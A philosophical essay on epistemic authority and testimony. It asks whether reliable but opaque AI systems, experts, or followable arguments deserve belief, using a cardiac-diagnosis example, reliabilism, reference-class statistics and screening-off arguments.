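# Epistemic authority and AI testimony: reliability, shown reasoning and community checks

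## What testimony, expertise and epistemic authority are

An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than a given person to know about a subject that the person has reason to defer to it. Doctors are epistemic authorities for most patients, as tax advisers are for most people filling in a return. Philosophers usually study such authority together with testimony, which is a statement that a speaker offers for others to believe on the speaker's word. People learn most of what they know from testimony, including their own date of birth. Both topics belong to social epistemology, the part of the theory of knowledge concerned with how people gain knowledge through others.

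Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat gets the same diagnosis from three sources. Her doctor, who is trained, licensed and accountable for mistakes, examines her and a recording of her heart, and tells her that she has premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers and are usually harmless. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes on such recordings than the doctor gives the diagnosis without an explanation. A stranger she knows nothing about takes her through an argument for it, and she finds every step convincing. How far she should believe each of them depends on what entitles a source to be believed, and philosophers disagree about that.

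### Epistemic dependence

The patient cannot check the diagnosis herself, and her position is a common one. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, and that his own irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence means believing something on grounds that another person has and that one cannot check oneself.

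In Hardwig's formula, person A has evidence for a proposition, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the proposition is then rational, even if B has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, cannot judge A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. His main argument is that otherwise most people's beliefs in a complex culture would be irrational, because people together know far more than any one of them can learn, and the more the culture knew, the less rational its members would be.

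Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are no evidence for the proposition. They show only that A is in a position to know. Many readers will disagree, since a patient who hears a competent doctor's diagnosis surely has more reason than before to think it is right. Hardwig anticipated this objection and replied that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

Hardwig holds that a chain of people taking one another's word has to end with someone who has the evidence. The doctor can be that person, but there may be no such person behind the AI system's diagnosis. The hospital and the engineers who tested the system have reason to think it accurate, but they need not have the grounds for this particular heart diagnosis. It is also unclear whether the system has grounds in Hardwig's sense.

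The patient could sensibly ask other physicians whether her doctor is competent, but she would then only be relying on more people. Hardwig regarded the ideal of always thinking for oneself as romantic, because someone who pursued it on every subject would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

Scientists are in the same position, even inside their own field. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, on an experiment with short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. One of the authors, William Bugg, told him how the work was done. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then divided the analysis, going through more than two million photographs and measuring 300,000 events to find the 47 that counted. One group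 spent about 60 person-years on its share, which was about a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about.

More time would not have changed this. They were all experimentalists and could not have revised the theory in the ways the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine. It would also have been pointless for one person to try, because the result would have been obsolete long before that person finished. Collaborations have grown since. Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated* describes a paper on the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors, whose names and affiliations fill 24 of its 33 pages.

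It is not obvious who in such a team knows the result. Hardwig suggested in 1985 that either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence for it or fully understanding it, or the team knows it and no member does. His 1991 paper pursued vicarious knowledge and made trust central to it. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) reconstructs the situation Hardwig seems to have had in mind. Each member has first-hand evidence for one premise, and a single member understands how the premises support the conclusion. Nobody has sufficient evidence that the others did their parts properly, but nobody has evidence that they failed. Hardwig held that the members can still know the conclusion, provided they trust each other and are trustworthy in both character and competence.

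Several philosophers, including Elizabeth Fricker and Jonathan Adler, think this overstates the blindness. *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, by Miller and Freiman, reports their objection that people who lack direct evidence for a claim normally have plenty of indirect evidence, such as agreement among several sources, signs that the informant is sincere and competent, and experts' successful predictions. Miller had answered in 2015 by comparing two scientists whose colleagues each announce a discovery. One colleague has good evidence and the other has defective evidence, but the two listeners have exactly the same information about how trustworthy their colleagues are. Only the listener whose colleague has good evidence gains knowledge, so some of what makes the difference must lie in the colleague's evidence, outside the listener's head. The comparison seems right, but it establishes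 less than Hardwig wanted. It shows that indirect evidence is not sufficient for knowledge, but leaves open whether a listener can do without it.

### Hume and Reid on testimony

That open question is the oldest dispute about testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces one side to David Hume and the other to Thomas Reid, both eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers.

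Hume's followers, known as reductionists, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Otherwise, they say, people could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger they had no particular reason to doubt. Some reductionists require evidence that people in general mostly tell the truth. It is hard to see how anyone could collect this evidence, because checking Alice's reports requires Bill's, checking Bill's requires Carly's, and nobody has time to confirm much history or biology in person. Other reductionists require only evidence about this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. That is easier to get, but critics reply that it is still too much to ask of a three-year-old listening to her parents, or of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel and seems justified in believing the answer.

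Reid's followers hold that a hearer has a right to believe what people say unless she has a reason to think the statement false or the speaker unreliable. Reid compared testimony with perception. People trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he thought nature (or God) had likewise disposed them to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to have some sense of when not to. The standard objection is again gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook that aliens have dropped, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers ate some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still seem irrational. Lackey's own position borrows from both sides by requiring that the speaker in fact be reliable and that the hearer have at least enough reason for belief not to be irrational.

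Hume's demand is hardest for the patient to meet with the AI system, even though it has the best record. She may have seen her doctor be right before, but she almost certainly learned of the system's low error rate from the hospital or the manufacturer, so her reason for believing the system is itself testimony from people. Reid's presumption does not obviously help her either, because his argument for it concerns how human beings are made, and whether a machine can testify at all is disputed. The case for wanting some positive reasons to trust a source looks stronger for one this unfamiliar than for a passer-by giving directions.

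If the patient believes the diagnosis from the stranger in the waiting room because she followed the argument, she is not taking the diagnosis on the stranger's word. But she probably does take the argument's premises on the stranger's word, namely what such beats look like on a recording and how often they turn out to be harmless.

### Expertise, authority, reliance and trust

Expertise is competence in a field well above that of most people. On the best-known account, from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), an expert has many true beliefs about the field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Watson explains in *Expertise and Cognition* that this standard requires an expert to hold more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people, and also to pass a minimum threshold. The threshold makes expertise partly absolute, so the best healer in a village where nobody knows much medicine is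 not an expert just by being the best there.

Hardwig defined experts by their sustained and relevant inquiry, which outsiders can sometimes observe. He rejected defining them by the truth of their views because it would then often be impossible to say who is an expert. Others define experts by recognition. Quast quotes Stichter as saying that if someone declares himself an expert, the rest of us can reply, "Only if we say you are." Grundmann disagrees in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, insisting that being an expert is different from having the reputation of one, since frauds can have that reputation and competent people can be unknown.

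Epistemic authority, unlike expertise, is a relation between two parties. A second-year medical student may be an authority on heartbeats for her grandfather without being an expert, while an eminent cardiologist may not be an authority for an equally eminent colleague. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A is an authority for S in a given domain, at a given time and with respect to a given epistemic goal, such as gaining true beliefs, if S truly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach that goal, and if A has this ability because A is in a substantially better position than S.

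Jäger thus requires actual superiority, S's recognition of it, and a readiness to help. The recognition requirement has a drawback. Under it, an AI system with an excellent record would not be an authority for a patient until she learned of that record. It seems simpler to define authority as superiority and treat recognition separately. Some accounts also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange rejects these accounts, arguing that AI systems intuitively already serve as authorities. This will not persuade people who hold such accounts, since they can conclude that the intuition is wrong.

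Trust also differs from mere reliance, such as relying on a chair or the weather. In the strong sense, trust is reliance on an agent who could betray it. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that whoever trusts another person counts on that person's goodwill and is vulnerable to its limits, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports. Someone who correctly expects a selfish colleague to act selfishly, and plans around it, relies on him without trusting him. Coliva (2025), however, argues in *Hinge trust* against analysing trust as reliance with goodwill or some other ingredient added.

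Hardwig meant something close to this strong sense of trust when he wrote that scientific teams depend on trust in their members' character. Kappel requires much less: the trust that yields knowledge is a disposition to believe what a source conveys without inferring it from anything else, provided the disposition discriminates between good and bad sources and yields to reasons for doubt. The source need not be a person, so a patient can trust an AI system in Kappel's sense without any view on whether it has goodwill toward her. If second-hand knowledge requires trust in the source's character, it is much less clear that she can learn her diagnosis from the system.

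### Three questions

Lange distinguishes three questions: what an epistemic authority is, how to identify one, and how far to defer to one. People who argue about AI advice often treat them as one.

Whether a source is an authority for a patient depends on the source and its position relative to her. If it only has to be more accurate than she is, the AI system could be an authority on her heart before anyone had measured how often it was right.

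How an outsider can recognise an authority is a hard question about evidence. Hardwig thought that a patient could spot the more obvious quacks by asking good questions, but would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a real suspicion about her doctor. She cannot solve this by becoming an expert each time, because, as Levy (2024) observes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, nobody has the time, or often the capacity, to do so in more than a very few fields.

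Hardwig advised a layperson who has recognised an authority not to make her own diagnosis, even after reading up a little. In his view, she may refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the expert biased or dishonest, and she should suspend belief where she can if the experts are divided. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (Jarczewski, 2025) examines Linda Zagzebski's stronger and much criticised thesis that the authority's word should replace the evidence one already has.

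How people recognize epistemic authority is easily confused with what makes someone an authority. Susanne Wagenknecht, whose fieldwork Miller and Freiman describe, found that members of an interdisciplinary research team judged their collaborators partly by how well they answered requests for clarification and partly by formal signs such as a prestigious institution. Both help pick out people worth believing, but it does not follow that clear answers or prestige make them worth believing. Someone may think that only accuracy matters and still ask for explanations, because people who explain themselves well tend to be accurate.

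There are three main views of what makes a source an authority. The first bases authority on reliability, meaning that what the source tells people on the subject, in the conditions at hand, is mostly true. This view favours the AI system over the doctor. The second bases authority on shown reasoning, the ability to give justifications that others can follow and assess. *What is an expert?* treats this ability as the mark of expertise in matters of knowledge, and by this standard even the stranger deserves consideration. The third bases authority on standing in a community that sets standards and holds its members to them. Of the patient's three sources, only the doctor clearly has such standing.

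## The view that authority comes from being reliably right

On the first view of authority, a source deserves belief because it mostly gives true answers, which is what people who ask questions usually want. Whether the source can explain its answers or belongs to a profession matters only as far as it affects how often the source is right. The view draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs.

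### Process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman proposed the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He held that a belief is justified by how the person came to hold it, and that she need not be able to argue for it. As Durán and Formanek (2018) put the theory in *Grounds for Trust*, a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Seeing something nearby in good light is reliable for most people, while guessing is unreliable even when the guess is right. They borrow an illustration from Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck.

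S does not have to know that the process is reliable, which helps to explain how three-year-olds learn from their parents. Critics dislike this part of the theory most, since it seems to justify believing a source that nobody has any evidence for. Goldman added that S's belief is not justified if she had another reliable way of thinking about the matter that would have made her give the belief up. For example, a patient who ignores a warning that the recording equipment is broken is not justified in believing the diagnosis, however good the diagnostic system is in general.

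For the patient with the irregular heartbeat, the relevant process is taking the AI system's word about heart recordings. If the system is right about nearly all recordings like hers, her belief is justified, even if nobody can say how the system reached the diagnosis. Getting from there to authority takes a comparison. Suppose the system is wrong about 5 recordings in 100 and her doctor about 12. She will then have fewer false beliefs about her heart if she goes by the system. She may like having the doctor's explanation, but if she wants to know whether the extra beats are harmless, it would be odd to prefer an explanation that comes with more mistakes. (Some philosophers go further and argue from the better track record that she should set her own reasons aside altogether.)

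### Learning from words

Goldman's theory concerns the hearer's belief and does not settle what the speaker has to be like. Many philosophers have thought of testimony as a transfer of knowledge, in which speakers can pass on only what they themselves know. On this view, a source without beliefs could not teach anyone anything.

Jennifer Lackey argues against the picture in *Learning from Words* (2008). In one of her cases, a teacher named Stella rejects evolution on religious grounds but recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. She thinks it her duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils seem to come to know this, even though Stella does not know it herself, because she does not believe it.

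A critic can reply that the pupils' knowledge really comes from biologists, with Stella as a go-between. That reply does not apply to another of Lackey's cases. After a head injury and brain surgery, Bertha consistently mistakes one kind of animal for another and also consistently lies about what she thinks she saw. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and says that it was a deer. Lackey holds that someone with no reason to doubt Bertha can learn from her that there was a deer on the trail. The hearer is not merely lucky, because Bertha's two faults cancel out nearly every time, which makes her reports reliable on Goldman's theory. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from speakers' words and not from their beliefs, so the statement has to be reliable, whatever the speaker thinks.

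If that is right, a source's lack of beliefs does not by itself stop people from learning from it. A language model that answers from textbook material resembles Stella, because people who knew the facts wrote the textbooks. The system that reads the patient's heart recording is closer to Bertha, because nobody knew this patient's diagnosis beforehand.

Lackey's cases show that a hearer can learn something from a speaker who does not believe that particular thing, but they do not show that a hearer can learn from a source that believes nothing at all. Stella and Bertha have many other beliefs, and Stella's lessons are dependable precisely because she understands what the evidence supports. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio examines whether principles like "only knowledge yields knowledge" rule out extending this conclusion to AI systems. The easiest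 way to argue for the extension is to point to instruments, since people learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no beliefs.

Few people would call a thermometer an authority on the weather, even if it is reliably right. A defender of the reliability view could reply that it is one, in a very small domain. A better reply seems to be that people reserve the word "authority" for sources that can answer a range of questions, including ones nobody anticipated, and that some AI systems now do this.

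### Artificial epistemic authorities

In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can be authorities. Lange classes his account as functional, unlike accounts that require beliefs and reasons, such as Goldman's 2018 account. On a functional account, an authority need only be in a superior position, for example by being better placed to provide reliable information. Hauswald is concerned with systems whose main purpose is to supply information, rather than AI built to solve practical problems.

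Lange gives several reasons for thinking that some AI systems qualify as authorities. They already fill roles that human authorities used to fill, such as diagnosis and financial risk analysis. In some areas they make fewer errors than people do. The gap between them and their users resembles the gap between experts and laypeople. And their reasoning is hard for outsiders to follow, as an expert's often is. This last reason is weak, because being hard to follow doesn't make a source an authority. It only helps against the objection that an opaque source can't be one. The argument therefore has to depend mainly on superior accuracy.

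Hauswald thus asks philosophers to revise the standard concept of an authority so that it can cover machines. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as testifiers, counts him among the authors it calls "revisionary". Mizrahi (2025) replies in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that what cannot be held accountable cannot be an authority. This dispute is partly about the word "authority". The patient could set the word aside and still ask whether the system's accuracy gives her the same kind of reason for belief as her doctor's accuracy does. A functional account implies that it does.

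### Grounds for believing an opaque system

Even if reliability is what counts, someone has to find out whether a given system is reliable, and they usually can't do so by inspecting its reasoning. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. Durán and Formanek read this as a point about justification. On their reading, a person would have to be able to access and check every step of the computation, and for most scientific computing no human could do so in a lifetime.

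Their answer, computational reliabilism, applies Goldman's conditional to computers: a belief that comes from the results of a reliable simulation is justified, whether or not anyone can follow the simulation. Evidence that it is reliable then has to come from outside the computation, and they list four sources of it:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly represents the mathematical model behind it and solves it accurately. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
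- Robustness analysis. Researchers build a range of different models of the same thing and see whether they all predict the same result, which would suggest that the result is not a quirk of one model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, since methods that work tend to survive and methods that fail tend to disappear.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source on its own, because one expert's judgment may be idiosyncratic.

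Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman, who did not require anyone to justify the process itself. They think this leaves unexplained why scientists spend so much effort on testing. In their view, a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. For instance, if a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from random arrangements of households, its results are only as reliable as the program that generates the random numbers. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. In practice it probably ends when researchers run out of specific doubts, as it does with microscopes.

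They wrote about simulations, and not everything they wrote applies to machine learning. A simulation can usually be verified against the equations it is supposed to solve. A system trained on heart recordings has no equation that determines which recordings show harmless beats. Verification can establish that the training software did what its programmers intended, but most of the evidence for believing the diagnosis has to come from testing the system on cases whose answers are known.

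Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to such systems and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and error rates, data collection and curation, testing on unfamiliar data, and error handling. The second is the system's connection with scientific practice, meaning the expertise that goes into it and how well it incorporates established theories and concepts. The third is social and covers scientists' attempts to replicate results, their debates about them, and their decisions about how much evidence to require. No indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

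Durán insists that accuracy alone is not enough. His main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted for crimes or had been convicted. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán treats as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently not just memorised its examples. Durán still denies that they were justified in believing anyone to be a criminal on this basis. He argues that criminality is a social and legal category, and that the network had no connection with any theory or evidence about it.

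Durán is surely right about the conclusion, but a simpler argument also supports it. About 40% of the people in the photographs were criminals. In a town where only 100 of 10,000 people are criminals, a network that misclassified 5% of each group would correctly flag 95 criminals and wrongly flag 495 other people, so only 16% of those flagged would be criminals. This assumes the network would do as well on new faces as on Wu and Zhang's collection, which Durán doubts. Someone who cares only about reliability can therefore reject the network without asking whether it uses a respectable theory.

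The two arguments lead to different conclusions if the network really was right about nearly everyone it flagged, in towns of every kind. Durán says that Wu and Zhang would lack justification however accurate their network was, while Goldman's theory implies that beliefs formed with its help would be justified, at least if there were no reasons for doubt. To that extent, Durán's theory requires something besides reliability. Most readers will probably side with Durán at first, but it is hard to tell how much of that comes from a well-founded suspicion that such a network could not exist.

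### Accuracy and expertise

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, object to inferring expertise and authority from high predictive accuracy. They rely on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual virtues of the person who has it, such as good reasoning or open-mindedness. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that these systems do not show. But if a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. Ferrario and colleagues think debates about trust in AI and when people ought to rely on it should be about this hybrid. According to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice, an AI system on its own can have at most a weak authority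 in certain contexts.

A reliabilist can accept that understanding is evidence of reliability. A cardiologist who understands why certain irregular heartbeats are harmless can notice when a patient's history makes the case unusual, and can say what would change the diagnosis. These abilities make her more likely to be right about cases unlike those she trained on, so they are good evidence of her reliability where it has not been tested. The disagreement is over whether understanding matters to the patient in some other way. Suppose a system without that understanding were right as often as the cardiologist on every kind of case, including unusual ones. A patient who believed its diagnosis might lose a teacher and someone to answer her questions, but it is not clear what else she would lose. That loss would be a much stronger reason to deny the system the title of expert than to disbelieve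 it.

The hybrid is also not necessarily the better source. Suppose again that the system errs on 5 recordings in 100. If the doctor corrects three of those errors and wrongly overrules the system once, the pair is wrong about 3 in 100. If she corrects three and wrongly overrules it six times, the pair is wrong about 8 in 100, and patients would be better off with the system alone. Hospitals can settle which of these happens by measuring it, but not by arguing about intellectual virtue.

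In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) disputes a family of arguments for trusting AI systems as we trust human experts. The usual argument is that a patient is right to trust her cardiologist even though she cannot follow the cardiologist's reasoning, so she may equally trust an AI system that she cannot follow. Boisseau particularly disputes the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" to which laypeople may give the same blind trust. In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, a talk at the Collège de France, she also complains that people unscrupulously present these systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses.

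Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They argue that Boisseau's objections do not defeat the comparison on this reading. They add that AI is a new kind of case, in which something may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Majszak and Sartori's clarification helps, but the argument from opacity remains weak even for their purpose. The patient is right to trust the cardiologist because of something other than her opacity, such as her good record or the training and supervision behind it. If the system shares only her opacity, we can't conclude anything about whether to trust it. The opacity also differs, because other cardiologists can follow her reasoning and catch her mistakes, while the workings of a large neural network may be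 opaque to everyone. The comparison does show that a source's opacity to the patient is not enough to disqualify it. Reliabilists need no more than that, because they have a separate reason for believing the system, which is how often it is right.

### Reliable on which questions?

That reason is complicated because a source can be more reliable on some kinds of question than on others. Suppose an AI system takes a test with 950 questions about common heart conditions and 50 about rare ones. It answers 930 of the common questions and 20 of the rare ones correctly, for a total of 950 out of 1,000. A doctor who takes the same test does worse overall but better on the rare conditions.

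| | Common (950 questions) | Rare (50 questions) | All (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 930 right (97.9%) | 20 right (40%) | 950 right (95%) |
| Doctor | 850 right (89.5%) | 30 right (60%) | 880 right (88%) |

All of these figures are correct, but which source counts as the authority depends on which figures are used. The overall figures also depend on the mix of questions. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have rare conditions, the same system would be right about 69% of the time and the same doctor about 75%. This is the reference-class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, a source's record differs between classes, and it is not obvious which record bears on the case. Reliabilists also face this problem in their basic theory, since "reading heart recordings" and "reading recordings of rare conditions" both describe the process that produced the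 patient's belief.

Narrower classes match the patient's case more closely, but they contain less data. Twenty right answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 54%, and in a class that contains only her own case, the system is right either 100% of the time or never. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, and this seems about right as a working rule. If the patient knows that her question is about a rare condition, she should use the 40% figure instead of the 95%. This knowledge is an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the system's word supports the diagnosis, rather than direct evidence that the diagnosis is false.

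Often, however, the patient will not know whether her condition is rare, because that is part of what she is asking. She knows only what the system told her, so she needs to know how often it is right when it gives that answer. Suppose that the system diagnosed a common condition each time it missed a rare one, and never mistook a common condition for a rare one. It then diagnosed a common condition 980 times and was right 930 times, or 94.9%. It diagnosed a rare condition 20 times and was right every time. So if the system tells a patient that she has a rare condition, she has excellent reason to believe it, although the system recognises only 40% of such conditions. If it tells her that she has a common and harmless one, she can be fairly confident, unless something else, such as her family history, points to a rare one.

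Developers can get this wrong on a large scale. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment. It had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgment. The clinicians may sometimes have been the ones who were wrong. Durán also discusses a system for predicting pneumonia risk that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors tended to assume that all the patients it described received the same care. A doctor who assumed this could have sent home asthma patients who did well only because they normally got extra care.

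Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over "an appropriate range of cases", rather than as a past record. This is an improvement, because a record from one hospital matters to a patient elsewhere only if it shows what the system would do there. But much of the definition depends on what counts as "appropriate", and the theory does not say how to choose the range. For the patient, the range has to consist of cases like hers in the respects that affect whether the system gets them right. Identifying those respects takes some knowledge of how the system fails, which is harder to get when the system is opaque.

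### Right once or right every time

Even for a fixed class of questions, a model's measured reliability depends on how its answers are scored. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model attempted them repeatedly. The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries, and they succeeded at least some of the time in every group. When a group counted as passed only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the same five passed 86% of groups on average, with a range of 81% to 92%.

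A source that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will answer four questions without a mistake 89% of the time, but twenty only 54% of the time. Someone who asks one question and acts on the answer can use the 97% figure. But a hospital that runs a system on every recording, or a company that runs twenty automated steps in a row with nobody checking in between, needs to know how often the whole run is correct.

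The 96% to 98% also doesn't measure these models' accuracy on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five current models had got wrong in four tries. That leaves out the many easy questions that no model misses. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are more worrying for someone who wants a picture read than for someone asking about a text. A user would have to know both of these things to apply the figures to her own question.

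The results also undermine the habit of judging ability at hard tasks by performance on easy ones, which works well between people. If a doctor cannot count the mugs on a table, her patients have good reason to doubt her reading of a heart recording, because people who have the hard skill normally have the easy one too. Kelly and colleagues point out that models which fail such easy tasks have also contributed to formally verified results in advanced mathematics. A model's success or failure at one level of difficulty is therefore weak evidence about its reliability at another, so a user needs its record on the kind of question she is asking.

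Someone who knows nothing about the subject can still detect inconsistency. If she rewords her question and gets a conflicting answer, she knows that at least one of the answers is wrong. A system that misreads the same kind of recording in the same way every time gives her no such warning, and she can discover its mistakes only by comparing its answers with known ones.

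## The view that authority comes from reasoning others can follow

If a question is still open, nobody can check an AI system's answer against a known one. But if the system gives its reasons, someone who understands them can judge the answer directly. On the view that authority comes from reasoning others can follow, it should make no difference whether those reasons came from a cardiologist, a language model or a stranger.

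The view is clearly right for some claims. Suppose an AI system with a terrible record gives 89 × 97 = 8,633 as proof that 8,633 is not a prime number. Anyone can check the multiplication in a minute, and then the system's record doesn't matter. It also wouldn't matter if the system's makers wanted to deceive people, because a prime number has no such factors.

The view also avoids the reference-class problem. If the patient with the irregular heartbeat can follow an argument about her own heart, she does not have to work out which class of cases she belongs to. An unknown researcher or a newly released model can be worth believing without a track record.

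### Screening off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, makes this idea precise in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they only assert their claims, a listener should believe the geologist much more. If they give equally good technical arguments, and the listener can follow them and finds that the references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage. Credentials do not cancel arguments in the same way, because a good argument still beats a bad one when the speakers are equally qualified.

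Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a sprinkler that runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Learning that it is night gives someone a reason to expect a slippery pavement. But if she already knows that the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night tells her nothing more, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the language of probability theory, the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Yudkowsky thinks that arguments stand between truth and expert opinion in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and those arguments lead experts to believe them. An expert's belief is then evidence for a claim only because it is a sign that good arguments exist, and someone who has the arguments no longer needs the sign:

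P(claim | argument, source) = P(claim | argument)

Suppose a reader has seen the argument for a claim. Learning who or what produced the argument does not change the probability of the claim if she can judge every step, the argument omits nothing relevant, and nobody chose it for its effect on her.

Yudkowsky concedes that an argument the listener cannot follow is only impressive noise, that good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that judging a step may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. He thinks this leftover authority is small, which seems right when a competent reader evaluates an honest person's argument.

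A bigger difficulty is that the equation concerns how good an argument is, while a reader knows only how good it seems to her, which depends partly on the arguer's skill. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two dice add up to seven, so someone who learns that one shows a six can work out that the other shows a one. Similarly, if an argument seems excellent, a reader who learns that its author can make almost anything seem excellent has a reason to think less of the argument. Facts about the source can therefore matter even to a reader who has gone through every line.

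### Judging the argument and judging the arguer

In *Experts*, Goldman distinguished two ways in which an argument can give a layperson reason to believe its conclusion. She may have good grounds for the premises and see that they support the conclusion, which he called direct argumentative justification. Or she may be unable to judge the argument, but notice that the speaker answers every objection and rebuts the other side's evidence, and infer that he probably knows the subject. Goldman called this indirect argumentative justification. (He also discussed other ways to choose between experts, such as looking at their track records.)

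Only direct justification makes the source irrelevant. Someone who judges the speaker's performance still relies on the speaker, with some extra evidence of his competence. The patient in the waiting room is probably doing a good deal of this, since she cannot check the stranger's premises about heart recordings and judges him by how well he seems to know the subject.

Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Still, a good performance used to be some evidence of knowledge, because it was hard to give one without knowing the subject. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that AI has broken the link between good writing and good mathematics. People who could write a clear paper in the style of a mathematical field had usually spent years learning the field, so a busy reader could ignore a badly written proof of a famous conjecture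 with little risk of missing a correct one. A language model can write in that style whether or not the proof is correct.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, generalises the point by calling features like fluency "honest non-signals". A language model's fluency is real, but it does not indicate organised knowledge as a person's would, because fluent text is very easy for the model to produce. A model states invented facts as fluently as correct ones. Maynard suspects that this does not trigger people's ordinary defences against bad information, although he allows that people may learn to discount fluency, as they learned to discount advertising.

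Even readers who can judge each step of an argument are more likely to make a mistake somewhere if there are many steps. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that the rules of demonstration are certain but the people who apply them are fallible, so the conclusion of a long demonstration is only probable. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, each is 99.9% likely to be sound, and errors are independent. The chance that every step is sound is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For a proof with 100 steps, it is about 90%.

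This is less alarming than it looks. The theorem may be true even if the proof contains a mistake, and mathematicians can often repair one. Checking again also helps a great deal: if a second reading catches nine errors in ten, the chance that the 1,000-step proof is sound rises from 37% to about 90%. Hume himself observed that mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, and more confident still when their friends approve of it. (Software that checks formal proofs can reduce the risk much further.)

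But a long argument helps an arguer who does not care whether the conclusion is true. One bad step anywhere among the thousand is enough to reach a false conclusion, while the reader has to check them all. Writing a thousand steps used to take so much work that few people would have done it for a conclusion they didn't believe, but it takes very little work with a language model.

### What an argument leaves out

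An argument can also mislead when every step is sound. Suppose the stranger in the waiting room correctly explains that extra beats like the patient's are usually harmless, but leaves out that they are more worrying in people whose close relatives died suddenly and young, as two of hers did. Most arguments outside mathematics only make their conclusions probable, so one more fact can reverse them, whereas no further fact could change the product of 89 and 97.

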